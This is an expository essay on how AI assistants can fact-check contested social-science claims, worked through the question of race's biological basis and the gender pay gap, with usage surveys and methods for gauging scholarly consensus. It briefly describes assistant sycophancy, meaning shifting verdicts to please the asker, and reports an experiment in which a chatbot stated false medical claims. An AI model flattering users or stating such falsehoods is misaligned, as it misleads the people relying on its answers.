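# AI assistants as fact-checkers for contested social-science claims

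## What an assistant is asked to do when a claim is contested

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, is a chatbot built on a large language model, a program that generates text after training on a very large body of writing. People ask assistants whether claims about people or society are true, for example that immigration lowers wages or that race has a biological basis. These claims are contested, meaning that informed people disagree about them because of the wording, the evidence or both. An assistant that answers is doing the work of a fact-checker, and contested claims are the kind human fact-checkers find hardest.

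Some claims are easy to check, mainly because other people have already settled what they mean, what evidence to use and which authority to consult. Suppose someone in the United States asks, "Did unemployment rise last month?" The assistant has to find and compare two monthly rates published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Bureau has a fixed definition of an unemployed person, which is broadly someone who has no job, is available for work and has looked for work in the past four weeks. It also publishes wider measures that include people who have given up looking, but by convention "the unemployment rate" means the narrower one. The assistant still needs some judgement, because a change of a tenth of a point is within the survey's margin of error.

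Suppose the question is "Does race have a biological basis?" No agency has defined "race" for this purpose, and geneticists, doctors and sociologists use the word differently. "Basis" is also unclear, so the right answer can be yes or no depending on what the question is taken to mean. The relevant evidence is spread across genetics, medicine, anthropology and history, and someone has to judge whose opinion counts as expert.

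### How an assistant produces an answer

Developers build the underlying model in stages. In the first, they take an enormous quantity of text, collected up to some date, and train the model to predict each next word, or piece of a word, from those before it. Each wrong guess leads to a small adjustment of the model's internal numbers. The model stores patterns from the text but ordinarily has no record of which document they came from. The text includes textbooks, journal articles, opinion columns and forum quarrels. How often a position appears in it depends on how much people write about that position, which is a poor guide to how well the evidence supports it.

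After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. They show it examples of good answers, have people or other models compare alternative answers, and adjust the model towards the ones that graders prefer. Many also write down principles for its behaviour and train it to follow them. For mathematics and programming, they can use a computer to check answers and reward the correct ones, but no answer key exists for most contested social claims. For those claims, training rewards answers that graders prefer or that follow the written principles. Whether an assistant gives a verdict, lays out two sides or declines to comment therefore depends a good deal on its developer's choices during this further training.

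The style of an answer, as well as its content, can affect whether people believe it. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were trying out a new health assistant. The chatbot gave them false information, including that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants found the information more credible when the chatbot wrote in a more conversational style, and a small warning icon was not enough to counter this. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check the information, which nearly half did when they had the option. Those who clicked may already have been warier, and the claims were medical, so we can only guess how far the result applies to subtler claims about society.

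With retrieval, the assistant also searches for documents and draws on them in its answer. This mostly solves the problem of dates and lets the reader see where a statement came from. It is nearly enough to answer the unemployment question. For the race question, the search returns documents that use the key word in different ways, and the choice of search terms favours some documents over others, so a person or the model still has to weigh them.

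### Four sources of disagreement

People who argue over a social-science claim may disagree about its wording, the evidence, which experts to rely on, or values. These sources of disagreement are easiest to tell apart when one of them accounts for most of the dispute.

"Women earn less than men" can refer to the typical pay of everyone who works full time, or to the pay of men and women with the same job, hours and experience. The gap is much larger on the first reading than on the second. Two people who quote different figures may agree on all the facts but read the claim differently.

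In 1994 the economists David Card and Alan Krueger reported that fast-food restaurants in New Jersey had not cut jobs after the state raised its minimum wage, compared with restaurants across the border in Pennsylvania. In 2000 David Neumark and William Wascher repeated the comparison using payroll records instead of Card and Krueger's telephone survey, and found that employment had fallen. Both pairs asked the same question but had different evidence, so rewording the question would not have resolved their disagreement.

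In 2014, Lawrence Patihis and colleagues asked several groups questions such as whether people can repress a traumatic memory and later recover it accurately. Practising therapists were considerably more inclined to say yes than research psychologists. The question "What do psychologists think?" therefore has at least two answers, and the choice of group determines which one an assistant gives.

*Values.* Rebecca Diamond, Tim McQuade and Franklin Qian (2019) found that San Francisco's 1994 extension of rent control helped covered tenants stay in their homes. They also found that it led landlords to withdraw housing from the rental market, which probably raised rents for everyone else. People can accept both findings and still disagree about whether the policy is good, because they weigh the interests of current and future tenants differently.

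Most live disputes mix several of these, and the race claim has something of all four. Each calls for different treatment. An assistant can clear up a dispute over wording by stating the possible readings, weigh the evidence, and say which experts it has in mind. It cannot settle a difference in values by citing another study, though it can show the asker exactly which parts of the question facts cannot answer. It is also a mistake to put a disagreement down to "different perspectives" when the data mostly favour one side, because that leaves out what the asker wanted to know.

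### The job, step by step

1. *Separate the senses of the claim.* A sense is one precise reading, definite enough for evidence to count for or against it.
2. *Find out what scholars think about each sense.* On some there will be a scholarly consensus, meaning wide agreement among the researchers competent on the question. On others there will not.
3. *Reach a verdict on each sense:* true, false, mixed or unknown. If the assistant does not know or cannot judge, it should say so outright, which is called abstention.
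4. *State how confident the verdict is.* Statements made with 80% confidence should turn out right about 80% of the time, a match known as calibration.
5. *Give the verdict plainly.* A reply is evasive if it offers no verdict on a question that the available evidence can settle at least in part. False balance is a related fault: it presents two positions as equally supported when the evidence or the experts clearly favour one.
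6. *Give every asker the same verdict.* An assistant that shifts its answer towards what the user seems to believe or want is showing sycophancy.

The order of the steps matters because an early mistake affects the later ones. If the assistant hasn't separated the claim's different senses before the second step, a count of expert opinion combines answers to different questions, and the confidence later attached to it doesn't apply to any particular claim. The second and third steps are separate because experts can agree even when the evidence is thin, and there can be good evidence on a point about which nobody has polled them.

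### How many people ask

In February 2026, 49% of American adults were using chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The most common purpose was searching for information, at 42% of adults, while 13% used chatbots for news. Haner (2026) reports in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* that in an August survey with a differently worded question, 15% said they got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% the year before. Most adults (65%) never do, and only 1% prefer chatbots to other ways of getting news. Of those who do get news from chatbots, 57% say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. Van Green (2026) reports in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8% say they use chatbots for this purpose.

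News use is an imperfect measure of fact-checking, however, because someone who asks whether immigrants commit more crime may not think of that as getting news. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) summarises a better guide, the 2026 survey by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. About 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the previous week, up from 11% in 2024. In the six countries the institute has followed since 2024, 18% had used it to answer factual questions, twice the share who had used it for news.

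Fewer people use assistants for checking in the strict sense. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people across its markets used chatbots for news each week, and that a third of these users, or about 3% of people overall, asked them to assess how reliable a news source was. This use ranked higher in places with little press freedom or little trust in news, such as Hong Kong, Turkey, Hungary and Romania. When the institute asked in 2025 where people would go to check a suspicious story, the most common answers were trusted news outlets, official sources and search engines, though *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong* notes that people under 35 were much more likely than older people to name chatbots. The habit is clearly established on the social network X, where users sent Grok and a rival, Perplexity, almost 1.4 million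 fact-checking requests between March and September 2025, according to an estimate reported by Indicator.

These figures probably understate how many people read AI answers to factual questions, because search engines now provide such answers without being asked. Seven in ten American adults get news from search engines at least sometimes, often to check whether a story is true (Reed, 2026, *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News*). *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% come across AI summaries in their search results at least sometimes. People who read these summaries may think of it as looking something up and not count it as asking an assistant.

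Estimates of how many people use AI for news depend heavily on definitions. In Britain, Ofcom's *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026) gives a share double the Reuters Institute's global figure, but Ofcom's survey covers a month, while the institute's covers a week. Ofcom's *News Report 2026* (2026) explains that its questions are also meant to capture news that people come across by accident, which raises the figures for every platform.

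Simon reports that 75% of people who ask AI factual questions trust the answers. Only 21% of people say they use AI because it is more reliable than other sources, while 64% cite speed and ease. Across 27 markets, the Reuters Institute found that 9% of people used chatbots for news but only 4% always or often clicked through to the underlying source, which is fewer than half of the chatbot users. An assistant's verdict will therefore often be the last thing a user reads about a claim.

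### How professional fact-checkers set verdicts

Fact-checking organisations developed routines for this job well before assistants existed. The American organisation PolitiFact picks a specific statement by a public figure, asks the speaker for evidence, looks for original data and consults experts. The reporter then proposes a rating and three editors vote on it. The scale has six points: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and, for ridiculous falsehoods, Pants on Fire. Snopes, which began by checking urban legends, has labels such as Mixture and Unproven for claims that do not fit on a scale from true to false. FactCheck.org gives its judgement in the article without a rating, and Full Fact in Britain writes its verdict in a sentence or two.

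In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler (2013) objected to the whole practice of rating. They argued that fact-checkers often treat a statement containing several facts as one fact, and assume that facts are unambiguous when people in politics are often arguing about how to interpret them. This objection has real force when a claim is contested. A reader who sees only the label "Half True" cannot tell whether the claim is true in one sense and false in another, has a single clear sense but split evidence, or is accurate but leaves out something important.

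How much this matters depends on the claim. Chloe Lim's *Checking How Fact-Checkers Check* (2018) compared ratings by PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. The two agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less in the middle of the scale. Sian Lee and colleagues (2023) later compared 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had rated, and found only one real conflict after allowing for small differences between the scales. The results are compatible because much of what fact-checkers rate is rumour and fabrication, on which careful people ought to agree. Most contested social-science claims would fall in the middle of the scale, where Lim found less agreement.

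Labels are quick to read and force the checker to commit to a judgement, which the writer of a long article can avoid doing. Full Fact's short written verdict keeps most of these benefits, and an assistant also has room to give a separate verdict for each sense of the claim.

Some of the professionals' habits don't suit an assistant well, though. PolitiFact puts the burden of proof on the speaker, which is reasonable when a senator has made an assertion but much less so when a curious person has asked a question, because a claim that nobody has backed up may still be true. Fact-checkers also choose their material and can skip a statement that is too vague to check. An assistant gets whatever people type, so part of its job is turning vague claims into ones that can be checked.

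## Separating the meanings of a claim, with race as the example

"Race has a biological basis" contains two vague terms, and an assistant can take them one at a time. "Race" might mean a subspecies, a set of people whose ancestors came from the same continent, or the box someone ticks on a census form. "Biological basis" might mean that biology draws the boundaries between the groups, that genes cause differences between them, or only that the groups differ in some measurable way. Many combinations of these are of no interest to anyone. The ones to keep are those that people have in mind when they argue, and each needs wording tight enough that two people who accept the same data would reach the same verdict. Five senses cover most of the argument about race:

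1. Humans divide into discrete biological groups, or subspecies, that match the familiar races.
2. People's genes form clusters that roughly follow the continents.
3. The race a person reports is a good guide to that person's genetic ancestry.
4. Inherited differences cause the gaps between racial groups in health or behaviour.
5. Race is a social category, and belonging to one affects the body.

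Evidence for one meaning of a claim about race is often not evidence for another. Genetic clusters could exist without any inherited difference in behaviour, and a category that society invented can still make people ill.

### Discrete groups or subspecies

The best-known evidence comes from *The Apportionment of Human Diversity* (1972), in which the geneticist Richard Lewontin estimated how much of human genetic diversity the conventional races account for. He took published data on 17 genes, mainly for blood groups and blood proteins, and sorted the populations into seven "races". He measured the diversity of each gene with a formula from information theory, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the frequency of the gene's i-th variant. H is zero when everyone has the same variant and largest when all the variants are equally common. Lewontin calculated H within single populations, then for each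 race as a whole, then for the species. The increase at each step is the diversity between the groups being combined. On average, 85.4% of the diversity lay within populations such as the Welsh or the Zulu, 8.3% between populations of the same race, and 6.3% between races.

In *The background and legacy of Lewontin's apportionment of human genetic diversity* (2022), the geneticist John Novembre interprets these numbers in terms of message length. If you wanted to send someone a person's gene variants in the shortest possible message, telling the receiver the person's race beforehand would shorten the message by about 6%.

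Lewontin acknowledged that he had to make some arbitrary choices. For example, he gave small, isolated populations the same weight as large ones, which exaggerates the differences between groups. Winther (2021), in *Lewontin 1972 The Apportionment of Human Diversity Apportionment Check and Recalculation*, also found arithmetic errors for every gene and calculated a corrected split of 86%, 7% and 7%. The main result has still held up. According to Novembre, later studies using other kinds of genetic data found that roughly 80 to 95% of variation lies within populations. The share between races is less certain because it depends on how people are grouped into races, and one later analysis put it at about 12%. Skin colour is an exception, with about 91% of its variation lying between populations, so people who judge by appearance will tend to overestimate how much groups differ in the rest of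 their genes.

Lewontin's percentages alone don't support his conclusion that racial classification has virtually no genetic or taxonomic significance. In *Human Genetic Diversity and the Nonexistence of Biological Races*, Long and Kittles (2009) calculated F_ST, a standard measure of the share of variation between groups, for eight human groups and got 0.119. When they added chimpanzees, it rose only to 0.183. A statistic that rises so little when the sample includes another species is a poor test for subspecies, so an assistant that cites "85% within groups" as proof that human subspecies don't exist is giving a weak argument for a correct conclusion.

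There are better arguments that the familiar races aren't subspecies. Biologists have no agreed threshold for a subspecies, but they usually look for fairly sharp boundaries or for lineages that have been separate for a long time, and the familiar races have neither. Lewontin pointed out that nobody would confuse a Papuan with a South American Indian, yet nobody can say objectively where to draw the line between them across Polynesia, Micronesia and Melanesia. Royal (2023), in *Science, Society, and Dismantling Racism*, adds that human populations share an African origin, have exchanged genes throughout their history, and vary little by the standards of other large mammals. The family tree doesn't match the racial categories either. The ancestors of some southern African peoples branched off before the ancestors of Europeans and Asians separated from other Africans, so "African" isn't one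 branch alongside "European" and "Asian".

The claim is false in this sense, and an assistant can say so with high confidence. A looser definition of subspecies could make it true, but a definition that loose would also admit many more groups than the familiar races. Lewontin made a version of this point when he noted that calling every population a race would maximise the differences between races.

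### Clusters of genetic ancestry

The statistician and geneticist A. W. F. Edwards thought Lewontin had drawn the wrong conclusion from sound figures. Edwards (2003) argued in *Human genetic diversity* that most of the information distinguishing populations lies in the correlations among genes, which an analysis of one gene at a time misses.

He showed this with an invented example. Two groups are the same size, and each person carries one copy of a gene site with two variants, plus and minus. The plus variant occurs in 30% of group A and 70% of group B. The variance of a yes-or-no trait with frequency p is p(1 − p). Across both groups, half of the people have the plus variant, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Within each group it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The share of variation within groups is therefore 0.21/0.25, or 84%, almost the same as Lewontin's figure.

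If you have only one site to guess a person's group from, the best you can do is to put everyone with a plus in group B and everyone else in group A, and you will be wrong 30% of the time. With nine such sites, independent of one another within each group, you can go by the majority. You will then misplace a member of group A only if five or more sites show a plus. The probability of that is the sum, for k from 5 to 9, of C(9,k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(9−k), where C(9,k) is the number of ways to choose k sites out of nine. It comes to 0.099, so the error falls from 30% to about 10%. Edwards extended the example to 100 sites. Members of group A then have 30 pluses on average and members of group B have 70, with a standard deviation of about 4.6 in both groups, so there is practically no overlap. At each of those 100 sites, 84% of the variation still lies within groups.

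A computer can recover the groups even if nobody has labelled them beforehand, by comparing everyone with everyone else. Over 100 sites, two people from the same group will match at 58 on average, and two people from different groups at 42.

Most genetic variation is within groups, yet a person's ancestry can be inferred from their genes. Novembre argues that Lewontin and Edwards were answering different questions. You can predict little from someone's race about which variant they have of a typical gene, but you can infer a lot about their ancestry from a great many of their genes. The number of genes compared also matters for the popular statement that two people of different races may be more alike genetically than two people of the same race. Novembre cites a study by Witherspoon and colleagues that compared people from distinct populations. When they used 100 genetic sites, two people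 from different populations were more similar than two from the same population about 20% of the time. With many thousands of sites, this never happened.

Edwards's groups were imaginary, and he gave them gene frequencies that differ more than those of real populations do for most genes. In 2002 Noah Rosenberg and colleagues looked for clusters in real data on 377 genetic markers from 1,056 people in 52 populations. They used a program called *structure*, which sorts people into however many clusters the researcher requests and allows a person to belong partly to several. They gave it no information about where anyone came from. When they requested five clusters, the results largely matched Africa, East Asia, Oceania, the Americas, and one broad region from Europe through the Middle East to Central and South Asia. When they requested six, the extra cluster consisted mostly of the Kalash,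 a small isolated people in Pakistan. In the same data, 93 to 95% of the variation lay within populations and only 3 to 5% between the major regions, so the study supported both Lewontin's finding and Edwards's.

David Serre and Svante Pääbo objected in 2004 that human variation is mostly gradual, and that the clusters appeared because the researchers had sampled some places and skipped those in between. Rosenberg, Mahajan and colleagues (2005) tested this in *Clines, Clusters, and the Effect of Study Design*, using 993 markers and more than 367,000 runs of the program. The clustering depended little on how evenly the sample covered the globe, and much more on the number of markers and people. They also found that Serre and Pääbo were partly right, since genetic distance between populations grows steadily with geographic distance. It also jumps slightly where an ocean, the Himalayas or the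 Sahara lies in between. Crossing one of these barriers adds about as much genetic distance as travelling 3,100 kilometres without crossing one. Geographic distance alone explained 69% of the variation in genetic distance, and adding the barriers raised this only to 73%. Some populations, such as the Hazara of Pakistan and the Uygur of western China, split about evenly between the Eurasian and East Asian clusters.

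In this sense the claim is true, as long as the assistant keeps the word "roughly" and says that the differences are small and mostly gradual. It should also say that the number five came from the researchers' settings. Rosenberg and colleagues wrote that their evidence for clusters was not an endorsement of any particular concept of "biological race".

### Self-reported race as a guide to ancestry

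In large American samples, the race people report predicts their genetic cluster very well. Hua Tang and colleagues (2005) compared the two for 3,636 people who identified as white, African American, East Asian or Hispanic, and found only five mismatches. Rosenberg's team concluded in 2002 that self-reported ancestry was good enough for many purposes in epidemiology, except in recently mixed populations.

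That exception covers a large part of the population of the Americas. Khan, Gogarten and colleagues (2021) based *Recommendations on the use and reporting of race, ethnicity, and ancestry* on their work for TOPMed, a large American programme of genome studies. They note that people who identify as Hispanic or Latino have widely varying proportions of African, Native American, Asian and European ancestry. The labels also vary by country, and someone who counts as Black in the United States may not in Brazil. Tang's result is compatible with this, because people in the same cluster can have quite different mixtures of ancestry, and a label can identify the cluster without revealing the mixture.

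Doctors usually need to know whether a patient carries a particular genetic variant, and race is only a rough guide to that. Sickle cell disease is more common among people of recent African descent and cystic fibrosis among people of European descent, but Royal stresses that both occur in other populations. A doctor who rules out either disease because of a patient's race will miss cases.

In a 2023 report on population labels in genetics, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine recommended that researchers stop using race as a proxy for human genetic variation. It advised them to choose labels that suit the study's purpose, explain the choice, and where possible measure environmental influences directly instead of using race as a proxy for those too. The committee accepted some use of racial labels in research on health inequalities, where researchers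 may be studying the effects of racism itself. These recommendations concern research practice and don't imply that race and ancestry are uncorrelated. If they were, race would be useless as a proxy, and there would be much less need to warn researchers against using it.

Self-reported race is a fair guide to broad continental ancestry in some countries, but a poor guide to the ancestry of people with mixed backgrounds and to most individual genes.

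### Inherited causes of group differences

The next sense is still too broad to judge, because "health or behaviour" covers traits with very different evidence. Inheritance is clearly important for a few traits, such as skin colour and the risk of kidney disease, which is raised by variants in the gene *APOL1* that are common in people of recent West African ancestry. The Duffy blood group, one of the genes Lewontin studied, also has about 26% of its diversity between races, far more than is typical.

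Inherited differences are probably not the main cause of most racial gaps in health. Khan and colleagues write that cases where they are the main cause are likely "the exception rather than the rule". Their paper offers recommendations, not a new measurement of causes, but it fits what Lewontin found about typical genes. They also warn against assuming that a genetic variant associated with a disease explains why the disease is more common in one group, which is a common mistake.

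The argument is fiercest over behaviour and intelligence. A trait is heritable when genetic differences account for much of its variation within a group. This doesn't show that a gap between groups is also genetic, though people sometimes argue that it does. Lewontin gave the classic reply in 1970. If you grow half the seed from a genetically mixed stock in good soil and half in poor soil, the differences in height within each plot will be due to genes, but the difference between the plots will be due to the soil.

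Newer methods have not settled the matter. A polygenic score adds up thousands of small genetic effects to predict a trait such as height or years of schooling. Most of these scores come from studies of people with European ancestry and predict less well in other groups. They can also reflect environmental differences that correlate with ancestry, so comparing the average scores of two groups is an unreliable way to explain a gap between them.

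Without direct evidence, one can start from what population genetics predicts. Novembre explains that if natural selection has not acted on a trait, most of its inherited variation should lie within populations, much as it does for single genes. Selection can produce larger differences between populations, as it did for skin colour, but how much it has done so for other traits is still largely unknown. Many population geneticists think any inherited group differences in behaviour would be negligible compared with the known effects of environment. Others think some differences more likely than not exist, and that society should prepare for their discovery. Lewontin conceded in a 2003 lecture that his work did not prove there was no gene for such differences, and added that nobody had ever found one.

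An assistant can therefore say that inheritance explains some group differences in physical traits and disease, that it is probably a minor cause of most health gaps, and that nobody has shown it to cause the gaps in behaviour or test scores. It should not present this last point as proof that there are no inherited differences, or treat the lack of such proof as a reason to think the genetic explanation is as well supported as the environmental one.

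### A social category with bodily effects

In the remaining sense of the claim, society creates the categories, and the consequences then affect people's bodies. Lujan and DiCarlo (2024), in *Misunderstanding of race as biology has deep negative biological and social consequences*, list several ways this happens, including exposure to pollution, poor neighbourhoods without affordable healthy food, imprisonment and the stress of discrimination. None of these requires a genetic difference between the groups.

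Medical treatment may be another route. Lujan and DiCarlo cite a survey of 222 white American medical students and residents in which 40% of those in their first two years believed that Black people have thicker skin than white people. They also cite an Atlanta-area hospital where white emergency patients were more likely to get painkillers than Black patients. They attribute that difference to false beliefs about biology, which is plausible, but prescription records can't show what the doctors believed.

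Saying what it means for race to cause something takes some care. Kasirzadeh and Smart's *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) discusses the statement that a woman named Nora would not have been refused admission had she not been Latina. To judge it, we have to imagine a Nora who is not Latina, and it is unclear whether to change only what the admissions officer sees or also her family, schooling and neighbourhood. Someone who regards race as a social position would change much more than someone who regards it as ancestry. Researchers often avoid this difficulty by testing something narrower, such as how employers respond to job applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

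The claim is true in this sense, though the size of each effect is a separate question. But an assistant shouldn't offer this as the whole answer, because most people who ask about a biological basis want to know whether biology produces the categories, not whether the categories have biological effects.

### What philosophers disagree about

Someone could accept every finding so far and still ask which of these things is race. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, mostly over what the word "race" refers to.

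Michael Hardimon defends a deliberately thin biological concept of race. A "minimalist" race is a group of people who share certain visible physical features, a common ancestry and a geographic origin. Hardimon (2012) insists that the concept must carry no assumptions about intelligence, behaviour, worth or an essence that all members share. In *Why Social Constructionists Should Embrace Minimalist Race*, Hardimon (2022) argues that people who call race a social construct reject biological race only because they confuse it with the older "racialist" concept, which did include those assumptions. The main difficulty is mixed ancestry. *Rethinking Race*, a review of Hardimon's book in The Philosophers' Magazine, objects that many Americans have both African and European ancestors and fit neither group neatly. A defender can answer that many useful categories have unclear boundaries, though a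 category describes less as more people fall near its boundaries.

Quayshawn Spencer uses Rosenberg's results to argue that in one widespread American usage, which the government's census categories reflect, race words refer to the five continental populations that appear when *structure* produces five clusters. In his view, race in that usage is biologically real, even if it explains nothing about behaviour. The 2025 paper *The risk of biological race* replies that the match is poor. For instance, the Eurasian cluster groups Central and South Asians with Europeans, whereas the American census counts Indians as Asian. The government also keeps revising its categories. In 2024 it adopted a separate one for Middle Eastern and North African people, who belong to the same genetic cluster as Europeans. These objections are a problem for Spencer's claim about what American race words mean, but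 not for the existence of the clusters.

Sally Haslanger argues that races are groups that a society marks out by supposed signs of ancestry and then places above or below one another. One objection is that most people don't think they mean this by "race". Haslanger (2019), in *Tracing the Sociopolitical Reality of Race*, answers that our intuitions about a word don't tell us what the thing is. For example, she says, people can know when to call a household insect a silverfish without knowing what silverfish are, which took scientific research to find out.

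According to Peaceful Science's *What Is Race*, Chike Jeffers agrees that race is social but holds that it is cultural as well as political. If unequal power alone makes a group a race, races would disappear in an equal society, but if shared ways of life matter too, races could survive, and people might have good reason to want them to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a wider scholarly dispute over whether race is conceivable without hierarchy.

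Joshua Glasgow doubts both the biological and the social accounts of race. He challenges the social accounts by asking us to imagine a world in which all the groups now regarded as races have equal power and share one another's food, music and dance. Levine's *what would happen to race in a just world?* quotes him as saying that Hillary Clinton would still be white there and the basketball player Jeremy Lin would still be Asian. Glasgow infers that the ordinary concept of race must be about something other than power or culture. He thinks it is about visible bodily differences, and that no biological groups fit it well enough. He concludes that races are probably not real, or at most real in some way that is neither biological nor social.

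The example is persuasive about how people use the words, but it has less force against Haslanger, who never claimed to be describing ordinary usage. Hardimon can reply that Glasgow demands too much of biology. The dispute is about how far ordinary usage fixes the meaning of "race" and how closely something must match that meaning to count as race. More genetic data will not settle either point. An assistant can be firm about the findings and still tell the reader that philosophers disagree about whether anything they describe should be called "race".

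### From several senses to one answer

Few people want five verdicts in reply to one question. It makes sense to separate the meanings of a claim only when their verdicts differ, starting with the one the person most likely has in mind. A medical student who asks about drug doses needs to hear about ancestry and individual genes. For someone who asks the question without any context, two sentences would do: "Humans don't divide into biological races in the sense of subspecies, and the racial categories we use are social. Genes do carry information about where a person's ancestors lived, and that ancestry overlaps roughly with those categories."

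A dispute from 2025 shows what can happen when people skip this step. That March, President Trump signed an executive order titled "Restoring Truth and Sanity to American History". Among other things, it criticised an exhibition on race and sculpture at the Smithsonian American Art Museum for promoting the view that race is a social construct and not a biological reality, and quoted the museum's statement that "Race is a human invention." The museum's sentence is well supported as a statement about racial categories. It would be wrong if it meant that people from different continents have no average genetic differences. The order did not specify in what sense race is a biological reality, so it is hard to say which findings it disputes. An assistant that searches the web may find both the order and the National Academies report. Because the order contains no genetic evidence, the assistant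 should report it as a statement of government policy, not as one side of a scientific controversy.

### The same procedure for the gender pay gap

The same steps apply to the claim that women earn less than men. Francine Blau and Lawrence Kahn (2017) found that American women who worked full time in 2010 earned about 79% as much per hour as men. After they adjusted for education, experience, occupation, industry and several other factors, the figure was about 92%. People often have a third sense in mind, that women earn less because of discrimination, but neither the raw gap nor the adjusted one measures that. The adjusted gap could overstate discrimination because it may include differences that the researchers couldn't observe. It could also understate it, because adjusting for occupation removes any discrimination that keeps women out of better-paid occupations. An assistant can therefore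 say that the claim about average pay is true, that a smaller gap remains between similar workers, and that the share due to discrimination is uncertain.

### Whether assistants notice that a question is ambiguous

Researchers have mostly tested this with simpler questions. Sewon Min and colleagues (2020) found that more than half of a set of questions people had typed into Google had several plausible answers, often because the question left out a date or could refer to more than one event. Many of these ambiguities became apparent only when someone looked for the answer. The race claim also seems clear until one starts reading about it.

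Alisa Liu and colleagues (2023) gave language models ambiguous sentences and asked them to spell out the possible meanings. Human judges accepted only 32% of the attempts by GPT-4, then the leading model, compared with 90% of those written by people. The researchers also trained a smaller model to flag political claims that were misleading because of an ambiguity, using claims that PolitiFact had checked. It caught most of them but raised many false alarms, some of which pointed to real ambiguities that the fact-checkers had not mentioned.

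GPT-4 is now several generations old, and today's models would very likely do better on those sentences. *QuestBench* (2025), a later test by Belinda Li and colleagues, gave models problems that each lacked one piece of information and asked them to choose the question that would supply it. The best models did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only about 40 to 50% of the time on logic and planning problems, even though they could often solve the same problems when no information was missing.

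All of these tests are probably easier than separating the meanings of a contested claim. A missing date or number leaves a specific gap in the question, and filling it removes the ambiguity. A claim that uses "race" and "biological basis" has no such gap, so an assistant has to know the subject to see that the words have several uses. A better test would give assistants contested claims that specialists had already divided into senses. It would count how many of the important senses each answer separated and how often the assistant invented distinctions that don't affect the verdict.

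## Finding out what scholars believe

Once it is clear what a claim means, an assistant can check how many of the researchers who know the subject accept it. There are several ways to do this, and they can give quite different impressions of the same field.

### Ways of measuring agreement

The most direct way to find out what scholars believe is to survey them, putting the same statement to a defined group of researchers and counting the replies. This gives a percentage and lets people dissent in private. The percentage depends on who was invited, who replied and the exact wording. A survey can still be informative with a low response rate, since 10% of a profession is enough if those people resemble the rest. On a subject as charged as race, they may well differ from the rest, and the organisers can usually check this only to a limited extent.

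Learned societies issue statements, such as the one in 2019 in which the American Association of Physical Anthropologists wrote that "Race does not provide an accurate representation of human biological variation." A small committee usually drafts such a statement and a governing board approves it, so the wording tends to be careful. The statement shows what the profession's representatives will defend in public, but not how many members would have voted against it. Statements also go out of date. Wagner, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Anthropologists' views on race, ancestry, and genetics*, complained that the latest statements from two American anthropological societies, both from the 1990s, did not contain the word "ancestry."

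Open letters are weaker evidence, because a count of signatures means little unless we also know how many people declined to sign. In 2014, 143 geneticists signed a letter objecting to how the writer Nicholas Wade had used their research in a book about race. In 1994 the *Wall Street Journal* printed "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", a defence of intelligence research with 52 signatures. Linda Gottfredson, who organised it, later reported that she had invited 131 people to sign, so most of them had not.

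Another method is to count papers. John Cook and colleagues (2013) read the abstracts of 11,944 papers on climate change and found that 97% of those that took a position on the cause of global warming attributed it to humans. About two-thirds took no position, which is normal, because researchers seldom argue for what their readers already accept. Counting works less well for race, because a paper can use the word without endorsing any theory of race. Qian Wang, Goran Štrkalj and Li Sun (2003) found that articles on human variation in China's main journal of physical anthropology routinely used the concept of race. This is good evidence of the vocabulary Chinese scientists used, but weaker evidence of what they thought races were.

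A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, so it bears on whether a claim is true and only indirectly on what scholars think. Scholars' views can differ from its findings. Hristos Doucouliagos and T. D. Stanley (2009) pooled 64 American studies of the minimum wage and concluded that journals had favoured estimates showing job losses. After correcting for this, they found little or no effect on employment. Yet when a panel of leading American economists voted in 2013 on whether a federal minimum wage of $9 would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 34% agreed and 32% disagreed.

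Finally, an institution can appoint an expert panel to read the evidence together and write a report, as the National Academies did on population labels in genetics. The members can distinguish between meanings that a one-line survey question combines. But whoever picks the members has considerable influence over the result, and the wish for a unanimous report can hide disagreement.

### How wording moves the answer among anthropologists

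The survey by Wagner and colleagues is probably the most useful source on the race claim, because it asked the same people about many versions of the claim. The researchers collected 41,231 email addresses from the website of the American Anthropological Association and sent invitations. Between March and August 2013, 3,286 people, or about 8%, completed the survey. They rated 53 statements on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The published percentages cover the 1,918 respondents who were professional anthropologists rather than students.

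| Statement, slightly shortened | Response |
|---|---|
| There are discrete biological boundaries among races | 93% disagree |
| Racial categories are determined by biology | 88% disagree |
| Humans may be subdivided into biological races | 86% disagree |
| Race has no biological basis | 71% agree |
| Race has no genetic basis | 65% agree |
| Races don't exist | 59% agree |
| No races exist now or ever did | 53% agree |
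| Genetic data may be used to cluster people by continental origin | 37% disagree, 29% agree |

A journalist could use this survey to report either that anthropologists almost unanimously reject race or that barely half of them do. Much of the drop from 93% to 53% probably comes from people who think race is real as a social category. They have good reason both to reject discrete biological boundaries and to disagree that "races don't exist". So the 59% figure does not mean the other 41% believe in biological races.

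The gap between 86% and 71% is harder to explain. Some people may have balked at "no biological basis" because racial categories draw on visible features, and others because racism affects the body, but we can't tell which from the percentages.

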